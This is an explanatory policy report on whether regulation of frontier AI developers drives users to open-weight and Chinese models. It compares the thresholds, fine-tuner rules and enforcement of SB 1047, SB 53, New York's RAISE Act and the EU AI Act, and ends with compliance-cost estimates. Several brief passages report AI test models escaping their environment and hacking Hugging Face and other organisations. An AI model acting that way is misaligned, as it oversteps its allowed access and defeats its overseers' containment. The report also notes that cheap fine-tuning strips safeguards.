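# Whether rules on frontier AI developers push users to open-weight and foreign models

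## The argument and where it was made

Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. Two measures dominate the debate. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never took effect, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse. Opponents of such rules often object that users can switch to models that anyone can download, altered copies of those models, or models from China, whose developers may test less. If enough users switched, the rules could put the public at greater risk.

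### Models and how people reach them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Like any language model, it consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that combines them with the user's input. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the output is close to the desired text. Nearly all the value is in the weights. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, counts under 300 lines of code in the program for Meta's Llama 3.

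The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, stay with its developer or a licensed host, so people can use it only as a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models were the usual examples in the 2024 debate. Because weights are a file, a developer who has published them cannot recall the copies or control what people do with them.

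People often fine-tune open-weight models, training them further for their own purposes, which takes very little computing power. Howard describes Dolphin, a version of Qwen 2 that a third party fine-tuned in about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2's answer to a question about Taiwan's political status was that Taiwan had never been a country, while Dolphin's was that it is a sovereign state whose status is in dispute. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

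People commonly reach a model in one of four ways. They can use an app such as ChatGPT, where the developer runs the model and can filter both questions and answers. Programmers can send requests to the model from their own software through a developer interface, or API, which lets a company build a product on a model it does not own. A third-party host runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. It needs a contract with the developer to offer a closed model but can usually download an open-weight one. People with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model themselves, so no outside company sees their requests or can cut off their access.

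The person using an AI product often does not choose the model it runs on. A business that sells a writing assistant can change the model, and its customers may never notice. Using a Chinese model also does not require sending data to China, because an American host can run the downloaded weights on American servers.

### A chain of five links

In its full form the objection needs five things to be true.

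1. **Uneven coverage.** The rule applies to some models and misses others that could do the same job.
2. **A worse product.** The duties make the covered models less attractive, for instance by raising prices, delaying releases, adding refusals or creating a risk that access will end.
3. **Users leaving.** Some users respond by moving some or all of their work off the covered models.
4. **A less-tested destination.** They go to models whose developers test less, and not to another covered model or to no model at all.
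5. **Greater harm there.** The same people do more harm, or suffer more, with the new model than they would have with the old one.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A law might cover no Chinese models but leave the covered models no worse, if their developers were already running the tests it requires. Users might be angry about a price rise but stay because changing models is a nuisance. They might switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose models fall under the same law. Or they might move to a less-tested open-weight model and use it to summarise invoices, where weak safeguards against bioweapons make no difference.

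The proportions at each step of the argument also multiply. Suppose a rule causes the covered developers to lose a tenth of their use, and a tenth of that goes to less-tested models. Then one percent of the original use has moved to the models that worry the critics. That could still matter a great deal, because the people who leave are not a random sample. Someone whose requests a covered model keeps refusing has more reason to switch than someone drafting emails.

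### Three arguments that share a conclusion

People who warn that regulation will lead open-weight or Chinese models to dominate may have any of three mechanisms in mind. In *user flight*, duties make closed models more expensive or more restrictive, and their users leave. This is the five-link chain described above. In *open-weight deterrence*, the threat of liability stops American companies from publishing weights, so people who would have downloaded an American model take a Chinese one instead. These users need not have left a closed model. In *relocation*, developers move to another state or country, or withhold their products from the place with the rule.

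Claims about user flight, deterrence and relocation each need different evidence. Prices and usage figures help test claims of user flight, while deterrence depends on what Meta's lawyers would advise, and relocation on where companies do business. The remedies also differ and can conflict. The 2024 fight over SB 1047 shows how easily the three claims are confused, and most of what the bill's best-known critics wrote concerned deterrence and relocation.

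### What the critics of SB 1047 wrote

Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version would have applied to developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down copies under their control, and hire outside auditors. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recounts that Anthropic gave it measured support after winning amendments.

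Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed legal attack on the bill in a letter to Wiener of August 2. The firm wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the most advanced American models, and that this made it the worst time for new burdens. Later in the letter, it listed China among the places to which California might lose developers, which is an argument about relocation, not about users changing models. The firm also complained that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the argument that regulation drives users away from closed models, since a law that favours closed models ought to keep people on them.

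Its general partner Anjney Midha had been blunter in June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), he predicted that most startups would have to relocate, that liability would drive development "underground or offshore", and that legal risk would crush open-source AI research in the United States.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI and helped invent the training method behind today's language models, made the clearest case that such rules would deter developers from releasing models. He distinguished releasing a model's weights from deploying the model in a product. A developer can test a product and add safeguards, he argued, but cannot guarantee the safety of weights that other people will fine-tune, so a duty to show that a model is safe before release would in practice forbid release. At the time, Howard judged two Chinese open models generally stronger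 than Llama 3, the only serious American competitor. If California restricted its developers, he wrote, Americans who wanted full access to a model's weights would increasingly have to rely on Chinese software.

In the same essay, Howard also predicted that companies building applications would have to pay commercial providers of closed models to keep up. Both predictions can be right, since a researcher who needs the weights and a startup that only needs good answers would turn to different alternatives. But only the first would leave more people using less-tested models. Members of the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched, mentioned only the move to closed models, warning that SB 1047 would "increase reliance on proprietary systems".

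Howard proposed regulating the deployment of models but not their release. That would address deterrence, but it could make coverage more uneven. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude would have duties for their products, while a company that only published weights would have none. The duties would instead fall on whoever ran the weights, possibly thousands of small firms and individuals.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer who teaches and invests in AI, concentrated on the vagueness of California's bill. The draft he read required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause, although leading researchers could not agree on this. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others not to release their most advanced work. He thought contributors to open-source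 projects would suffer most because they have no revenue to pay for lawyers. Ng extended this deterrence argument to Chinese models in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He warned that if the United States kept hampering open source, businesses would end up using models that reflect China's values.

In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) worried that the bill would hurt universities and small developers, but did not mention foreign models. Her main objection was to the shutdown duty, or "kill switch", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they thought someone might delete it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised a similar objection in a letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that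 no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could shut down.

Of the 2024 texts, these passages come closest to describing user flight. They describe customers who avoid a covered model because of something the law does to it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 was a real case of users losing a model they relied on. Neither Li nor Lofgren said where customers who avoided covered models would go. Lofgren also warned that companies would stop releasing open models, and that they might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California.

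OpenAI had the most to lose from user flight because its business is selling access to closed models, yet it did not use the argument in 2024. In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) asked for federal rules in place of state ones, said that a federal framework would help the United States compete with China, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. OpenAI (2025) came closer to the argument a year later, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about California's next attempt at a law. It argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American rivals. This plainly describes uneven coverage, but as a problem of competition between companies. OpenAI did not argue that users would change models or that their doing so would affect safety.

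Rules can affect developers unevenly even without a foreign competitor. In R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of organisations and individuals pointed out that computing gets cheaper every year. A company that trained a model just above the cost threshold might be subject to the law's duties indefinitely, while a rival that trained a similar model for less six months later would have none. On this reasoning, the $100 million floor that exempted small companies would also exempt steadily more capable models.

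### The replies

Wiener replied that relocating would achieve nothing. The duties would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so a company could escape them only by giving up the fifth-largest economy in the world. He added that the industry had stayed after similar predictions about the state's privacy law. Andreessen Horowitz disputed his reading, saying the text contained no condition about doing business in the state and that developers could therefore avoid its burdens by leaving. If Wiener was right, the bill also covered Chinese companies with Californian customers. It would have been hard to enforce against a developer with no office or assets in the state, however, and people who had downloaded a model could keep using it without further contact with its developer.

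Wiener also said that the bill asked the big laboratories for little more than the safety testing they had already promised the White House. A law that barely changes what developers do gives users little reason to switch to other models, but it also adds little safety. He argued that a legal duty would still hold when competition tempted companies to drop their promises.

The dispute over open-weight models was partly about the bill's wording. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, traced the shutdown clause through its amendments. The June text limited the duty to derivatives that a developer controlled, but it also applied the duty to "a covered model" without any such limit. Li's complaint in August therefore had some basis. The final amendments made clear that a developer would not need to be able to shut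 down copies that others had downloaded.

On the remaining issue, liability, Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions fell short of reasonable care. This was a real possibility given how cheaply people can strip out safeguards, but Brookings argued that ordinary negligence law might already lead to the same result. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* went further in July 2024, when the bill still held developers to a stricter standard. It argued that withholding the weights of a model above the threshold might be the only way to comply. Some supporters were content with that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told the newsletter that if the bill stopped such releases, they should have been stopped.

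Both sides therefore agreed on much of the deterrence argument. They disagreed about whether withholding an American model would mean fewer dangerous models in circulation or just more Chinese ones. One reply to the concern about Chinese models was that China regulates AI too; the newsletter accountableai, in *SB 1047*, counted three Chinese AI governance laws. This reply is weaker than it seems, because the Chinese rules that Howard quotes concern social mores and the "correct political direction" of a model's output. A model can satisfy them without anyone having tested whether it helps to build a weapon.

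### The veto and after

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main reason resembles the first step in the argument. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". But he did not say that users would move to the uncovered models, which on his account could be dangerous even if nobody switched to them. Nor did he mention open-weight or Chinese models. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings. That complaint points towards rules based on risk, which might cover more models, and neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Ng wanted such rules.

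The veto also provides a rough check on the deterrence argument. A little over a year later, Fortune (2025) reported Midha telling a conference in Riyadh that, apart from France's Mistral and a few small American models, powerful open models were "really China's game right now". Critics had expected SB 1047 to produce this outcome, but it came about without the bill. China's lead does strengthen one part of the critics' case against any later law, because users now have a good Chinese substitute.

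Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked the state to toughen them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) reported that critics now objected that compliance costs would form a "moat" around established companies. If duties protect OpenAI from newcomers, they are not driving its customers to those newcomers. A rule can have either effect, depending on whom it covers. Duties that reach small entrants tend to protect established companies, while duties that apply only to the largest companies leave entrants free to take their users.

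### Europe as the precedent

The American critics used Europe as proof that companies withhold products. In her letter, Lofgren cited Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release an advanced Llama model in the European Union, and blamed the bloc's precautionary rules. Andreessen Horowitz cited the same decision and one by Apple. Both decisions are weak evidence about the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which did not begin to apply until August 2025. The article the firm cited about Apple's decision concerned a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large platforms.

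The Meta case is still useful because it combines mechanisms that the Californian debate kept confusing. Meta withheld an open-weight model from the European market, and Europeans who wanted something similar had to find another model, which might have been French, Chinese or closed. Meta did not move its offices, and no user chose to leave. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating European rules as something to build on. In its letter warning about Chinese competitors, OpenAI urged California to align with the standards that the United States and the EU were adopting, and named the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as a framework that could support serious safety testing.

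## Which developers and models the rules cover

A rule can fail to constrain a model in two ways. The law's definitions may exclude the model, for instance because its training took too little computing power, or they may cover it but the authorities have no practical way to make its developer comply. Legislators can close a gap in a definition by rewriting it, but they have far less power over a developer in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download.

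On paper, none of the main laws exempts open-weight or foreign models from safety duties. SB 1047, California's later SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all set their thresholds mainly by size. Coverage is still uneven because Chinese developers have built strong models with little enough computing to stay under the thresholds, people who fine-tune other companies' models almost never become responsible for them, and regulators have few ways to enforce the rules against a company that does no business in their territory.

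### The four laws compared

All four laws set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and models trained with more compute are generally more capable. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European one of 10^25.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
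|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for safety duties | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53 | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Open weights | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some paperwork, never from safety duties |
| When a fine-tuner takes on duties | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | Over 10^26 FLOP of its own | As in SB 53 | Over a third of the original model's compute |
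| Foreign developers | No territorial limit in the text | No territorial limit in the text | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Anyone placing a model on the EU market |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status, December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

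### California and New York

The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, would have covered an original model only if it met both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost floor. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold each year, but it could not have removed the cost floor.

SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for most of the risk assessment of altered copies. The developer had to assess what other people's modifications might do, including removing safeguards. A fine-tuner who spent less than $10 million had no duties. Read literally, the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" also left out copies fine-tuned for less than that sum, which make up nearly all fine-tuned copies. This was probably a drafting error, since the duty to assess modifications makes little sense without those copies.

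The bill could also have affected foreign developers. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off those customers' access. This would have affected a Chinese company renting servers in California, but not one training its models in China.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's 10^26 threshold but dropped its cost test. It also left out SB 1047's proposed ban on developers releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and relies on disclosure instead.

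The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers by revenue. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold must publish a short report on each new one, on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A company with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Only these large companies face civil penalties. Alibaba, the owner of Qwen, is far above the revenue line. A start-up with little revenue that published an equally large model would have to publish a report on it, but would not be fined for failing to do so.

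SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, because its definition of the term includes making a model available for modification or copying. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights only, so a company may still choose to release them. In practice, the duty to report incidents is lighter for developers of open-weight models, because they often won't discover misuse of a model that runs on other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, can see what people do with its service and may discover misuse that it then has to report.

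Fine-tuners are harder to classify. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train a model. On the more natural reading, someone who downloads a 10^26 FLOP model and adds a few hours of training has no duties under the law. There is some ambiguity because the compute count includes the original training run as well as later modifications, which could make anyone who adjusts a very large model a frontier developer.

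California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it cannot change them itself.

The two Californian texts also differ on harm that an uncovered model can already cause. SB 1047 would not have counted harm from information that a covered model gave out if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from sources other than a covered model. Those sources could have included an uncovered Chinese model, so the covered developer's burden would have fallen as its rivals improved. SB 53 excludes such harm only if the information is available from a source other than *any* foundation model, its term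 for a broadly trained general model. A developer therefore cannot argue that DeepSeek's model would have given the same answer. This keeps the safety standard from falling to that of the least careful developer, but it also preserves the difference between covered and uncovered models that might lead users to switch.

New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the revisions on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revised law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, so coverage may change without a new statute.

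New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is clearer about territory. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan would be covered if it was above the threshold. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours and share the cost of the office that supervises them. They must also file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years, and may not operate a frontier model in New York without it.

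New York's rules are less clear about companies that only host someone else's model. Large frontier developers must file, but the penalty clause covers "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without a current filing. If regulators read the clause broadly, American hosts would have a reason to ask whether the developer had filed. If they read it narrowly, only the developer would be at fault, and the host could keep hosting the model.

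### Europe's two levels and the open-source exemption

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply from a much lower threshold than the American rules, but they require little safety testing at that level. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video, according to guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That amount of compute is typical of a small model with one billion parameters. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

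The EU AI Act's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must notify the Commission of these models, test them (including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

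Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and, if they are outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and distribute the model without payment, the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the model does not pose systemic risk. Meta's Llama licence would probably fail the licence condition because it required companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which should meet the condition because it is one of the most permissive in use. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

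The EU's AI Act favours open-weight developers, as its critics say, but only by requiring less paperwork from them. Open-weight and closed models have the same safety duties if they were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and normally have none below that threshold. Because these duties depend on training compute, they favour developers who can train a good model with less of it, whether or not they release the weights.

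The rules leave a larger gap for fine-tuners. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. Even then, the Commission limits the documentation duty to the changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to outsiders, because a developer's own later training counts as part of the same model.

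The Dolphin version of Qwen 2, which Howard described in 2024, took about 0.03% of the original training time. If training time is a fair guide to computing, its maker used about a thousandth of the computing that would have made it a provider. Removing a model's safeguards takes similarly little computing, so the people who do it will almost never have duties under the Act. The original provider keeps its own duties if the model poses systemic risk.

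Fine-tuners who do not know how much computing the original model took use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

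### Where the open-weight models fall

A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

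6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The computing used to train DeepSeek's V3 is a third of the European systemic-risk threshold and about 3% of the American one. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, which added only a small fraction to that total.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe this kind of estimate, based on a model's architecture, and another based on the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 2.8 million hours of chip time, on chips that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, they would have done about 10^25 operations. Chips in large training runs often reach about a third of their top speed, so the hardware method also gives just over 3 × 10^24. At $2 an hour, the computing cost $5.6 million, about an eighteenth of SB 1047's floor. If Newsom had signed that bill, it would not have covered R1 or V3.

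The same formula, with the figures that developers have published, places other open-weight models of 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of EU threshold (10^25) | Share of US threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, China) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
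| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba, China) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, US) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

Meta's model is the only one over the European threshold, although V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. V3 took less than a tenth as much computing to train, partly because Meta's model uses all its parameters for every token. A threshold based on computing will therefore cover an inefficient developer before an efficient one with an equally capable model. This is good evidence that coverage is uneven, but the cause is efficiency, so a small American company could benefit just as much.

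Newer models are larger. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2. The formula uses the number of active parameters, so any estimate for K3 depends on assumptions. If K3 used the same proportion of its parameters as K2, about 90 billion would be active. It would then have crossed the European threshold with about 18.5 trillion training tokens and the American one with about 185 trillion. The European figure is only slightly more than K2 had and half of what Alibaba used for Qwen 3. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results, could add a good deal of computing that the formula leaves out but both SB 53 and the AI Act count.

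K3 is therefore probably near or above the European threshold, and probably well below the American one. As Chinese developers train larger models, more of them will come under the AI Act's safety duties without any change in the law. The California and New York laws, as written, leave a much wider gap, which may last for some time.

Unlike the American laws, the EU rules also let the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could include an efficient Chinese model that was strong enough. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, including V3 and R1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply, an extension that doesn't apply to newer models.

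### Enforcement

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines since August 2, 2026. The amendment that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems did not delay these powers. On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

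The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not say which companies had received the questions, so Chinese developers may have been among them.

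The best-known case concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the EU was investigating them over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case may show whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it does not, the rules have a gap even for the most heavily regulated companies.

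The European Commission accepts its voluntary Code of Practice as one way for a provider to show that it complies with the law, and signing reduces the paperwork. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed at the start of 2026. They may still be complying with the law in other ways. Meta also refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

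The AI Office intends to watch Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor developers, including DeepSeek and OpenAI. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models and noted that open weights complicate enforcement. More staff would help the Office examine a model and decide whether its provider had broken the rules, but they would not help it collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

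A dispute under European privacy and platform rules suggests that even a hosted product can be hard to remove. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection office demanded that Apple and Google remove DeepSeek's app from their stores. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that Google refused and that the app was still available in August. Removing the app would still have left the model available to download. An American or European company can host the same weights, and the AI Act does not treat that host as the model's provider, because it did not develop the model.

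A regulator's power over a developer depends more on what the developer could lose than on its nationality. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe, so the European Commission could threaten that revenue. A developer that publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe has little reason to respond to the Commission. An anonymous person who uploads a fine-tuned copy has even less reason to respond, and in most cases has broken no rule. Attorneys general in California and New York face the same limits and can threaten only much smaller fines.

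### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The federal government has no law like these and relied on agreements with companies in 2026. A June order took a voluntary approach to giving the government access to frontier models before release. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government wants minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

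These arrangements bind only the companies that join. The six that have joined include no Chinese developers and no companies whose business is fine-tuning other people's models. Coverage is therefore even more uneven than under SB 53, which at least places a legal duty on foreign developers above its threshold. But a company is unlikely to volunteer for commitments that would drive away many of its customers, and it can leave if they hurt its business.

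### China's own rules

Chinese developers also have duties at home. The Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies whose apps only call a model that someone else has filed go through a lighter registration. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 302 filed services.

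For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the content a model generates, and a separate bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is tested on from the second bank. The risks in the standard are mostly political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.

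The Chinese rules also cover only services for the public in China, so a company that just publishes weights for foreigners to download does not have to file anything under the Interim Measures. Filters around the model may account for part of a filed service's good behaviour, but people who download the weights do not get those filters. Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety promises that overlap with those of Western developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this overlap as an informal route to international rules, but foreign regulators cannot enforce voluntary promises.

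## How a duty on developers could drive users away

Uneven coverage does not drive users away by itself. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude do not know whether SB 53 required the model's developer to publish a safety framework. They notice a duty only if it changes the product, such as by raising the price, delaying a new model, making the service refuse more requests, or cutting off access. Published cost estimates suggest that current laws have very little effect on prices. Delays and the risk of losing access could matter more, though the clearest cases so far came from privacy law, export controls and companies' own decisions.

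### Higher prices

Almost any duty costs something. Developers have to pay people to test models, write documents and report incidents, and some laws add outside evaluators.

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit priced the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend a little over five months on internal tests, at a cost of about €644,000. Outside evaluation would add €410,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion that the nonprofit thought a developer would have to invest in such a model.

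Compliance takes up a larger share of the investment for smaller models. At 10^24 FLOP, the compliance cost falls only to about €824,000 while the investment falls to €61 million, so the share rises to 1.34%. These percentages would be higher if the investment did not include chip purchases and a year of salaries. For comparison, €824,000 is about a sixth of the $5.6 million DeepSeek spent on computing for V3.

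The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer low figures. But a critic of such laws reported estimates of a similar size. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to read the original RAISE bill and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At the highest salary in The Future Society's calculation, about €204 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost €574,000. The method is weak because the estimates were guesses and varied widely, and New York has since narrowed the law.

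Official estimates may also be too low. The US government estimated that complying with a reporting rule proposed by the Commerce Department would take 333 hours, while language models' estimates in AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. This is a reason to test what would happen if the true costs were several times higher.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two larger estimates that often appear in this debate: the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are for AI systems, such as a product for screening job applicants, which the Act regulates separately from the general-purpose models they are built on.

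Dividing the costs by revenue gives the largest surcharge a developer would need to recover them. The calculation below assumes that a large developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and releases four models a year. For the small developer, it uses Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, and assumes one release a year. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). The calculation uses the European cost for a 10^26 FLOP model and Rinehart's highest figure for New York, with euros converted at $1.15.

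| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $300 million |
| New models a year | 4 | 1 |
| Compliance cost | $7.2 million | $2.3 million |
| Surcharge needed | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Added to the output price per million tokens | 4 cents on $50 | 12 cents on $15 |
| Surcharge if costs are ten times higher | 0.7% | 8% |

The small developer would need a surcharge about ten times as large as the bigger developer's. Much of the work is the same whatever the company's size. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the same point about outside reviews, which may cost too much for companies with small budgets. If a law covered both developers equally, the difference in surcharges would push customers towards the bigger one. The example overstates Moonshot's burden, because the company's revenue is below SB 53's $500 million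 threshold and K3 is probably below the American compute threshold.

Developers might not pass these costs on at all. A company's profit from selling tokens is

profit = (p − c) × q(p) − F

where p is the price of a token, c is the cost of generating it, q(p) is the number of tokens customers buy at that price, and F is the fixed cost of compliance. A higher F reduces profit by the same amount at every price. The price that earned the most before the law therefore still earns the most after it, and a company that raised its price to recover F would lose more from departing customers than it gained. Writing a safety framework costs the same whether the company sells a billion tokens or a trillion, so it belongs in F.

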